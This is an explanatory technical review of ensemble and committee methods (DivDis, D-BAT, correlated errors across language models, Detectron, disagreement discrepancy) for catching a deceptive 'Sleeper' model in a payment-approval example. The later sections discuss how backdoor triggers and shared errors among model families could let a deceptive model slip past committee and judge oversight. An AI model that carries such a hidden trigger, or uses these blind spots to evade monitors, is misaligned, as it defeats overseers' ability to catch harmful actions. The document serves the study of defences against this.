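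A better approach is to make every member fit the labelled data by itself and reward differences only on other inputs. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, sampled those inputs uniformly from everything the network could receive. They worried that a small committee can agree by chance on inputs far from its training data. If five members each chose "hold" or "release" at random, they would all agree about 6 percent of the time. Their method improved uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs in regression tasks without reducing accuracy on familiar ones. They also proved that uniform sampling is the safest choice when nothing is known about future inputs. For photographs, however, nearly every uniform sample looks like static, and members that differ on static may still agree on a strange but realistic picture.

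*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that trains one network with several output heads. Each head must fit the labelled data, and the heads' answers must be close to statistically independent on unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. The method requires independence rather than disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite answer would rely on the same feature. DivDis then obtains labels for the inputs on which the heads differ most and keeps the most accurate head.

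In the hardest bird test, every waterbird in the training photographs was on water and every landbird on land, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. All methods had two members or heads.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, keeping the better member after queries | 36.0% |
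| DivDis | 82.4% |

Queries hardly helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both members had learned the background and neither was worth choosing. This is good evidence that diversity training can find a hypothesis that ordinary runs seldom reach. DivDis did less well on a standard set of celebrity faces, reaching 55.0 percent. A competing method reached 81.1 percent when tuned with labels for each group, but only 40.6 percent without them.

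Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT, which trains separate networks in sequence because training them at the same time was unstable. If p and q are the probabilities that the finished network and the new one give to "release", the new network pays a penalty on each unlabelled payment of

−ln[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If the finished network gives "release" a probability of 0.99 and the new network does the same, the penalty is 3.9. If the new network gives "hold" 0.99 instead, the penalty is 0.02. So when the finished network is a Sleeper that would release the large transfer, the penalty could push the next network towards holding it. The method assumes that some rule is right on both the training data and the new data, but it doesn't guarantee that the next network will find that rule.

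*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) tested both methods and found that they are sensitive to the choice of unlabelled examples and need a network whose built-in biases suit the task. Adding more hypotheses did not solve either problem, and the number of possible alternatives helps explain why. Twenty unlabelled payments allow about a million patterns of "hold" and "release", and a large network may be able to produce most of them while still fitting the past data. A few extra hypotheses cover very little of that range, so the result depends mainly on which patterns the network learns most easily.

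For the clerk's office, the choice of unlabelled payments matters most, because a pool with nothing like the large transfer can't help separate Careful from Sleeper. The same limit applies to Dasgupta and Tosh's pool of questions.

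## Do different language models make different errors?

Language models from different companies differ in training data, architecture and objective, so they form the most varied committee most designers can assemble, and a more promising one than networks that differ only in their random seed. But these language models still learn from overlapping text by similar methods, so their errors may overlap too.

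### Effective committee size

Suppose k models estimate the same number. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ². The effective committee size is the number of independent models whose average would have the same variance:

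n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) measured ρ on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, thirty models count as about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of models can count as more than 1.69. Errors in repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty such answers count as 1.10 independent ones.

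These correlations arise because the models are wrong about the same questions in the same direction. If a model's answers to one question scatter around a value a hundred times too high, averaging thirty of them removes the scatter, but the average is still a hundred times too high. Teams of thirty copies of one model reduced its typical error by only 1.7 percent.

Disagreement also changed substantially with little change in error. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, made them about four times as spread out but changed the error of a team of ten by roughly 1 percent at most. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the spread by 93 percent and left the shared error on each question almost unchanged. A committee that queries on disagreement should therefore compare its members' answers before they see one another's, because debate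 can remove the disagreement that would have triggered a query without correcting the mistake.

### Agreement when wrong

Effective size describes averages, but a committee that queries on any disagreement accepts a wrong answer only if every member gives it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models with four-option questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

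Pairs from the same company agreed more often, by 2 to 7 percentage points after adjusting for other features. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard. The regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 percentage points more often when both are wrong.

Part of this pattern may come from how the errors are measured rather than from flaws in the models. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the true answer and be marked wrong together. The chance figures also assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of exam questions. For the Fermi problems, at least, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that removing suspected errors in the answer key changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent.

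A related measure adjusts for accuracy directly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, define the similarity of two models as

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 65 percent of them if they were independent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is 0.42. Across more than 100 open-weight models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity to other developers' models rises with capability.

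They were mainly concerned with AI oversight, the use of language models to grade or train other models. As a judge, one large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41 percent. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that shared errors can cause this, because a judge that would have made the same mistake marks the wrong answer correct.

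### Why pairs cannot reveal joint failure

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of questions on which every member of a committee is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that any method that picks one of the members' answers, including a majority vote, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. A committee that queries whenever its members disagree will give a wrong answer without querying on at most β of the questions.

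Most studies report the average correlation between pairs, but that average doesn't determine β when a committee has three or more members. Suppose two three-member committees each process 100 payments, and each member must choose "hold" or "release" for every payment.

| Members that are wrong | Payments, committee A | Payments, committee B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 78 |
| One | 6 | 18 |
| Two | 12 | 0 |
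| All three | 0 | 4 |

In both committees, each member is wrong on 10 payments and each pair is wrong together on 4, so the correlation is 0.33 and the effective size is 1.8. The members of each committee also disagree on 18 payments, so both committees send the clerk the same number of queries. Yet committee A makes no unaided mistakes, while committee B makes four, one of which could be the large transfer.

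Majority voting reverses the ranking. It makes 12 mistakes with committee A and only 4 with committee B, so a designer who picks a committee for its majority-vote accuracy may pick the wrong one for querying.

Chen describes a simple process that produces joint failures. Suppose 5 percent of questions defeat every model, and on the rest each model is independently wrong 20 percent of the time. The correlation between two models' errors is only 0.17, but three models all fail on 5.8 percent of questions, and adding models cannot bring that below 5 percent.

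The usual way to extrapolate from pairs of models to a larger committee is a Gaussian copula. It gives each model a hidden score on each question, and the model is wrong if its score falls below a cutoff. The scores of different models are correlated because they share a common component. Unless that correlation is perfect, the predicted rate at which all the models are wrong together falls towards zero as the committee grows, so the copula cannot account for questions that every model gets wrong, however large the committee.

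To test the prediction, Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2 percent. A copula fitted to the average correlation predicted 2.1 percent (about seven problems), and one fitted to every pair separately predicted 2.3 percent (about eight). The prediction was accurate for pairs of models but underestimated co-failure by more as the committee grew.

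With only 17 co-failures, the 95 percent interval for the co-failure rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. Chen's automatic grader may also have rejected some correct answers, which would look the same as shared mistakes. Chen lists MATH-500 among the benchmarks that current models have saturated, yet the best of the 67 models scored only 83.6 percent. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they don't affect the mathematical point about pairs.

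Question format also mattered. Of 79 graduate-level science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong when choosing from a list of options, but 10 that every model got wrong when a written answer was required. In a large committee, some member will often guess the right option, which is enough to trigger a query. Lucky guesses help much less when a system writes its own plans or programs, so multiple-choice tests probably understate its co-failure rate.

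### Panels of judges

Developers increasingly use panels of language models to grade the outputs of other models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence implies another, using 1,000 examples that had each been labelled by 100 people. The panel's effective size was 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 examples, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

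The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best judge 71.8 percent. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Many of these examples are ambiguous, which makes some shared error unavoidable. But human annotators had an effective size of 5.8 by the same measure, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of it. (The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because their own majority defined the right answers.)

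The result looks better for a committee that queries whenever its members disagree. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 examples, and 290 of those labels were right. The unanimity rule would therefore have let through 29 mistakes, compared with 282 for the best judge alone. The judges chose different wrong labels on the other 22 examples that every judge got wrong, which would have triggered a query. However, the rule would have required 681 queries per 1,000 examples.

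More capable judges do not make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of judges on 400 pairs of responses. Five small open-weight models were right 66 percent of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Among leading models, the correlation was about the same for pairs from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

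The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small models was only 0.07. Adding the five small models to six leading ones raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies. Effective size is therefore a poor target on its own. Adding Coin, the hypothesis that gives "hold" and "release" equal chances, would also raise effective size, because Coin's errors are unrelated to the models' errors.

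The measure can improve while a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues changed the correct labels of some examples so that the new errors fell mainly on judges that tend to favour a response because of its position. After they changed 20 percent of the labels, the effective size implied by the votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but only 79 percent of the strongly supported verdicts were still right.

How many votes to require depends on which error costs more. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to questions. Using the hidden scores of the Gaussian copula, they estimated a correlation of about 0.6 between open-weight models of different families. For models that are each right with probability p, the copula predicts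 that even an infinitely large majority will be wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, this is about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for one model. Asking the same model several times helped even less, because the median correlation between its answers was 1.00.

Li and Hai then used the costs of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a case to set the number of approvals required. This reduced the cost of errors by 13 percent compared with majority voting, and by 16 percent when they also accounted for the correlations. When a wrong acceptance costs more, as in the clerk's office, the best threshold is usually stricter.

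A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split one when the models' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. Suppose each of ten models independently releases a good payment 80 percent of the time. For a bad payment, all ten release it together 10 percent of the time, and otherwise each independently releases it with probability 0.1. Ten votes for "release" are then about as likely for a bad payment as for a good one, so they provide almost no evidence that the payment is good. Eight votes out of ten are strong evidence, because a bad payment almost never gets exactly eight.

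Agreement among one model's own answers is an even weaker signal. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants from a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from models in the 2025 GPT-4.1 family. On hard science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often but had slightly higher overall accuracy. Agreement predicted correctness in every test, but never strongly. An exploratory comparison found that GPT and two smaller Claude models gave the same confident wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

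### Do different families still help?

Different language models often make the same errors, but an error is rarely common to all of them, which is the case for mixing model families. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent. All 15 models answered incorrectly on only five questions (1.6 percent).

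The unanimity rule would therefore have made at most five unaided mistakes, while the best model made 29. Three of the five questions were poor tests of the models: one required a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. But the rule would have needed a lawyer's answer to at least 205 questions, two-thirds of the total. A fair comparison would let the best model query just as often, on the questions where it was least confident.

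In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that their errors were more correlated within families (0.67) than between them (0.53). The 17 models were equivalent to about 2.9 independent voters, by a different formula based on how many separate patterns the errors form. On 2.5 percent of questions, the best model was right and a weighted vote was wrong. Giving each family one combined vote recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on those questions. A committee that queries on any disagreement would query all of these questions, because the best model dissents on each one.

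Diversity helps most clearly when the members are about equally good. Chen compared a committee of three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model. The mixed committee's vote was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average on one benchmark, but the gain on MATH-500 was smaller and not statistically significant. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6 percent compared with teams of copies. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

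Knowing which companies made two models is only a rough guide to whether the models will fail separately. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better guide in text that 38 models wrote in response to open-ended prompts. They measured how differently two models write by using a compression program, which saves more space by storing two texts together when the texts share patterns. They then counted how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks.

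Unlike Kim and colleagues' baseline, theirs accounted for wrong options that most models tend to choose. On a scale where zero is chance agreement, shared errors fell from 0.167 for the model pairs with the most similar writing to 0.086 for those with the least similar. The association held on all ten benchmarks after adjusting for capability and similarity of meaning. This is evidence that some kinds of diversity reduce shared failure, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

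So a committee from several model families is worth having if a person can answer its queries, but much less useful if the system must settle every case by a vote.

### Would deceptive models deviate together?

A designer worried about Sleeper wants to know whether several models would release the same large transfer, but these studies cover errors involving facts, reasoning and preferences.

Shared mistakes give some reason for concern, because whatever common data or training methods lead models to the same wrong answer could also lead them to the same hidden deviation. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. If one model did derive from the other, it might also have inherited any planted behaviour. A designer should count such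 a pair as one committee member until someone explains the match.

Low overlap is weaker evidence of safety than high overlap is of danger, because a test on a few hundred ordinary payments would almost certainly miss a shared deviation as rare as Sleeper's.

Deceptive deviations may also have different causes from factual errors. Many factual errors come from missing knowledge or a tempting wrong option, while a deceptive hypothesis deviates when some condition holds. If an attacker planted a secret phrase in one company's training data, only that company's model would respond to it, and the other members would dissent even if all the models shared most of their factual errors. But the condition could also be part of the situation itself, such as a transfer too large for anyone to reverse. Models with few factual errors in common could then deviate on the same payment without communicating.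 Overlap in factual errors could therefore overstate or understate the risk of models deviating together, and these measurements don't show which is more likely.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving models from several families the same training records, all consistent with both Careful and Sleeper. They would then present payments on which the two hypotheses differ and count how often all the models release the same payment. To separate the effect of the records from the effect of earlier training, they would repeat the test with a different set of records for each family. If joint releases remained common, the families would probably share a tendency that existed before the experiment. If joint releases became rare, varying the records would be a promising way to build a safer committee.

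## How well does ensemble disagreement detect distribution shift?

A committee whose members have learned different rules provides protection only if they disagree when a dangerous input arrives. The inputs that matter most for safety, such as the large transfer, are often unlike the training data. A difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift, and researchers have tested for a decade whether ensembles can detect it.

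Ensemble disagreement has three uses: flagging a single unfamiliar input before the system acts on it, estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs, and testing whether a shift harms the model, since many do not. Only flagging could stop the large transfer, because the other two need a batch of payments, and the money may be gone before the clerk's office has collected enough of them.

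### What an AUROC of 90 percent buys

Most studies of flagging report AUROC, the chance that an unfamiliar input scores higher than a familiar one. AUROC summarizes performance across all alarm thresholds, so it can be high even when performance is poor at the one threshold that is practical for an office.

Suppose the scores of familiar and unfamiliar payments follow bell curves of equal width. If the office can query only 1 percent of familiar payments, it will catch about 30 percent of the unfamiliar ones at an AUROC of 90 percent, and half of them at 95 percent.

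When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most alarms can also be false. If one payment in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 percent of unfamiliar payments and 5 percent of familiar ones, about one flagged payment in 530 is unfamiliar.

### The early case for ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. Its predictions should be uncertain, since no digit is the right answer for a letter. The entropy of its average prediction on letters rose as they added networks, and much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which still made confident predictions for some letters. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, so disagreement may fail to detect an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

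Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the first large comparison under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They distorted photographs in 16 ways, at five strengths each, and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives this gap in percentage points for the median distortion and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distortions exceed.

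| Method | Small photographs, median | Small photographs, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling, which tunes a network's confidence on ordinary data, helped much less once the data changed. The ensemble led most clearly under the more damaging distortions, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. The ensemble also did best on news text and, at most levels of shift, on predicting ad clicks.

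Ensembles performed best but were still unreliable. In one test, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on data that included sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again beat every other method, but fewer than 65 percent of the predictions they made with at least 90 percent confidence were correct.

### Does the committee add anything?

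The usual explanation for these results was that networks trained separately agree where the data constrain them and drift apart elsewhere. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. If the uncertainty of a prediction is 1 − Σ p², where p runs over the probabilities of the possible answers, then

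uncertainty of the average prediction = average uncertainty of the members + variance among the members

Like mutual information, the variance measures only disagreement between members, so it accounts for all of Careful and Sleeper's joint uncertainty about the large transfer. Only the variance requires a committee to measure it.

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members signals distribution shift beyond what the members' own uncertainty shows. If it does, members with a given level of uncertainty should disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. Across 13 ensembles of five networks each, disagreement was higher on shifted images overall. But at any given level of member uncertainty, it was nearly the same on both kinds of image, with differences that were either a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Disagreement rose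 because the individual networks were less certain, which could have been measured from a single network.

They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network of equal accuracy. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) of about 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. The ensemble and the larger network also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one. Ensembles that mixed architectures were no more robust than their accuracy on ordinary images predicted.

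Ovadia and colleagues had found no benefit from doubling the number of filters in a single network. That is compatible with Abe and colleagues' result, because the wider networks were no more accurate under medium or strong shift, while Abe and colleagues chose a larger network that matched the ensemble. Such a network can be hard to find, and Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a dependable way to improve a model. Dern and colleagues' theorem that an ensemble of wide models behaves much like one wider model probably explains the match.

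Unlike ensemble variance, the variance from exact Bayesian inference rose on unfamiliar inputs even after Abe and colleagues allowed for the noise in the data. They therefore advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples, which weakens the case for applying Bayesian mixture guarantees to ensembles.

This result shows that, in image classifiers, disagreement between confident ensemble members is not, on average, a special sign of distribution shift. A committee of Careful and Sleeper could still be useful, because an average over thousands of images could easily hide one input on which a lone careful member disagrees with the rest.

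### Where ensembles stand in benchmarks

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods and found no overall winner. One of the strongest combinations tested on ImageNet scored 96 percent on "far" images, which are easy to detect, but only 82 percent on "near" ones. The main comparison doesn't include deep ensembles, so it doesn't show how they rank against the other methods.

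*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how well 18 methods separate clean ImageNet photographs from mildly corrupted ones. Mahalanobis distance, which needs no committee, performed best, but it had been trained on corruptions of the same strength and lost its lead when the strength rose by one level.

Other scores computed from a committee's predictions often worked better than disagreement. A "shallow ensemble", one network with several output layers, did best among the methods that produce many predictions. When Mucsányi and colleagues scored it by mutual information, a measure of disagreement, instead of its best-performing measure, it performed only at the level of an ordinary single network. In all twelve methods of this type, including deep ensembles, mutual information and the members' average uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least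 0.78. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that variance adds little.

Changing the seed does not produce a much better detector either. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports AUROCs between 86.9 and 88.0 percent on one set of nature photographs for five ResNet-50s trained from scratch on ImageNet, with confidence in the top class as the score. The five networks may still miss different pictures despite their similar AUROCs.

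How much an ensemble disagrees depends on the kind of shift. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to classify satellite images, then altered the images. Heavy blur raised mutual information, which measures the networks' disagreement, from 0.02 to 0.29, and raised the entropy of their average prediction from 0.08 to 0.75. Rotating the image by 90 degrees raised the entropy only to 0.10, and covering part of it only to 0.17. Mutual information can't exceed that entropy, so the networks must have disagreed little in both cases.

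Low disagreement may be correct for a rotated field, since it is still a field. It is more worrying for the covered patch, because a hidden trigger might look like a small local change.

Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* that ensembles miss some shifts because they don't compare new inputs with the training data, so disagreement rises only if the members happen to respond differently. In their tests on simulated car aerodynamics, airfoils and crashes, the ranking of ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes changed with the dataset and the measure of success.

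### Unfamiliar inputs with confident answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no adjustment will fix this. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate them. If a picture of an aeroplane has the features that mark a dog, the network will confidently label it a dog. Any uncertainty it has is about which label to choose, and it has learned nothing about whether the picture belongs in its training set.

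In tests of 14 image classifiers, uncertainty scores with a threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones. The scores also often mistook familiar images for unfamiliar ones. Ordinary photographs that contain several objects have more than one reasonable label, and the classifiers were so uncertain about them that the AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar images fell to about 60 percent.

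Li and colleagues extend their argument to ensembles and Bayesian methods. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior settles on one set of weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. To demonstrate this, they fitted a final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated its posterior with the Laplace method. As they added training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened, approaching that of a single network.

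This objection is strong against approximations around one solution but weaker against an exact posterior. More data removes uncertainty only about questions the data can settle. The ratio of Careful to Sleeper stays at two to three however many routine payments arrive, so an exact posterior would still show disagreement about the large transfer, while a Laplace approximation around Sleeper would not.

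Their definition of failure also includes some harmless cases. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another treated more than 95 percent of the examples in a second collection as familiar, but that collection sets the same task, so many of the model's confident answers may have been right. For the clerk's office, too, where a payment came from matters less than whether the system will handle it wrongly.

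### When disagreement equals error

Yiding Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021 that when they trained two networks on the same data with different seeds, the share of test inputs on which the networks disagreed was close to the share that either network got wrong. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so this would make it possible to estimate accuracy on unlabeled data.

Query by committee relies on the same equality, which holds there because the truth is a random draw from the posterior. Jiang and colleagues replaced that assumption with a calibration condition. Among all input-answer pairs where a fraction v of training runs choose the answer, the answer must be right a fraction v of the time.

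Let v(c) be the fraction of runs that choose answer c for some input. Two random runs agree with probability Σ v(c)². One random run chooses answer c with probability v(c), and calibration makes that answer right a fraction v(c) of the time on average, so the run's average accuracy is also the average of Σ v(c)². Subtracting both from one gives

average disagreement = average of [1 − Σ v(c)²] = average error

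If the runs split 80 to 20 on every payment, two of them disagree 32 percent of the time. If the ensemble is calibrated, each run is also wrong 32 percent of the time.

Disagreement can understate error when networks share mistakes, because a unanimous wrong answer adds to error but not to disagreement. Based on the agreement rates D'Amour and colleagues published, disagreement missed about a third of ResNet-50's error on both ImageNet and ObjectNet. It missed more than half of the error for McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT.

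Kirsch and Gal pointed out in 2022 that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, so the error estimate may fail when it is most needed. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid.

### Correcting the estimate with a line

Christina Baek and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2022, called agreement-on-the-line. Earlier work had shown that, for many shifts, networks with higher accuracy on ordinary data have predictably higher accuracy on shifted data. The relation is a straight line after a transformation with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

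Φ⁻¹(rate on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(rate on ordinary data) + b

Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows such a line, the agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. A designer can therefore fit a and b to agreement rates, which require no labels, and use the fitted line to estimate a network's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on ordinary data.

In a rough check using D'Amour and colleagues' figures, a line through the agreement rates of ResNet-50 and BiT has a = 1.30 and b = −1.32.

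| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | ObjectNet accuracy if it equalled agreement | ObjectNet accuracy estimated from the line | Actual ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 49.1% | 34% | 25.9% |
| BiT | 86.2% | 74.7% | 54% | 52.0% |

The correction removes most of the error, but this example only illustrates the method and doesn't test it, because two points always fit a line. Where accuracy did not follow a line, agreement usually did not either. A designer can check agreement without labels, so its failure to follow a line can serve as a warning that the method is unreliable. This is an observed pattern, with no guarantee that it will hold.

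### Training a critic to disagree

Separately trained networks may agree only because training tends to produce the same rule each time. Another approach is to train a new model, called a critic, to disagree with the deployed one. D-BAT uses this idea to build committees, and two methods from 2023 use it to test for distribution shift.

Tom Ginsberg and colleagues' Detectron tests whether a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs has shifted from the training data. It trains a model, called the critic, to fit the original training data while disagreeing with the deployed model on the batch. Fitting the training data forces the critic to agree with the deployed model on most inputs that resemble those data, but it can still disagree on inputs whose labels the data don't determine. Detectron reports a shift when the critic disagrees significantly more on the batch than a critic trained the same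 way does on unshifted inputs.

Elan Rosenfeld and Saurabh Garg used a critic to put a limit on the model's error. Disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which a critic disagrees with the model on new data, minus the rate on old data. If the critic were the true rule, disagreement with it would simply be error, so

error on new data = error on old data + discrepancy between the model and the truth

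Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic to maximize the discrepancy, which is its rate of disagreement with the model on new data minus the rate on old data. They assume that the true labels, which are unavailable for the new data, would give a discrepancy no larger than the critic's. If the critic disagrees with the model on 2 percent of old payments and 32 percent of new ones, the discrepancy is 30 percentage points. If the model is wrong on 5 percent of old payments, its error on new payments is then at most 35 percent, plus an allowance for the limited sample.

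That assumption can fail if the critic is too restricted. In one standard set-up, the critic is the deployed model with a single adjustable layer added at the end. If the model has learned to discard information about whether an account is known, the critic may be unable to use it, even though the correct answer depends on it.

Both methods train the critic on a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements, because gradient descent can't optimise that count directly. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, December 2025) proved that when there are more than two possible answers, a critic can minimise either method's substitute perfectly and still not disagree as much as it could. Detectron's substitute averages −ln p over every answer except the deployed model's, which pushes the critic to spread its probability over all the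 others.

Suppose there are five answers. One critic gives the model's answer 1 percent, a rival answer 96 percent and the other three 1 percent each, so it clearly disagrees. Another gives the model's answer 40 percent and the rest 15 percent each, so it still agrees. Detectron's loss is 3.46 for the critic that disagrees and 1.90 for the one that agrees, so training prefers the wrong critic. Marchant and colleagues replaced the loss with

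−ln(1 − probability the critic gives to the model's answer)

which is 0.01 for the critic that disagrees and 0.51 for the one that agrees. With only two answers, such as "hold" and "release", the losses are equivalent and the flaw disappears.

The experiment applied the correction to medical records with five levels of heart disease and repeated each setting 500 times. AUROC here measures how well the test separates shifted batches from ordinary ones.

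| Records in the batch | Detectron's original loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.1% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 100.0% |

Rosenfeld and Garg compared losses for their upper bound on error across 130 combinations of shift and model. The corrected loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80 percent of them. A larger discrepancy is better because a weak critic makes the bound too low. Even with the corrected loss, the true error exceeded the bound more often than it should have at high confidence levels.

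These are the most encouraging results for disagreement under shift. A critic can search for an alternative rule that ordinary training rarely finds, and ten records are enough for a fairly good test.

### A trigger that looks ordinary

Benchmarks usually change thousands of inputs at once, often in obvious ways, but Sleeper's condition might occur only once in a million payments. Adding one such payment to a batch of 50 can raise a critic's disagreement by at most 2 percentage points, which would rarely stand out. An accuracy estimate for the whole million would change by 0.0001 percentage points.

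The office could train a critic for the large transfer alone, to fit all past records and output "hold" on that transfer. It would probably succeed, since Careful is a rule that does both. But a flexible network can also make an exception for a single routine invoice, so the existence of a dissenting critic is weak evidence of distribution shift. The difficulty of learning the exception would be a better signal. An exception should be harder to learn for an invoice with thousands of near-copies in the records than for a transfer unlike any of them. If Sleeper instead reacts to an odd reference number on an otherwise routine payment, that difference could disappear, and the critic would give no useful warning.

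Planted triggers, also called backdoors, are an example of this problem. An attacker adds training examples that pair a marker with a wrong answer. In 2017 Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a network to read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The network's accuracy on ordinary signs stayed high, so tests on those signs would not have revealed the sticker's effect.

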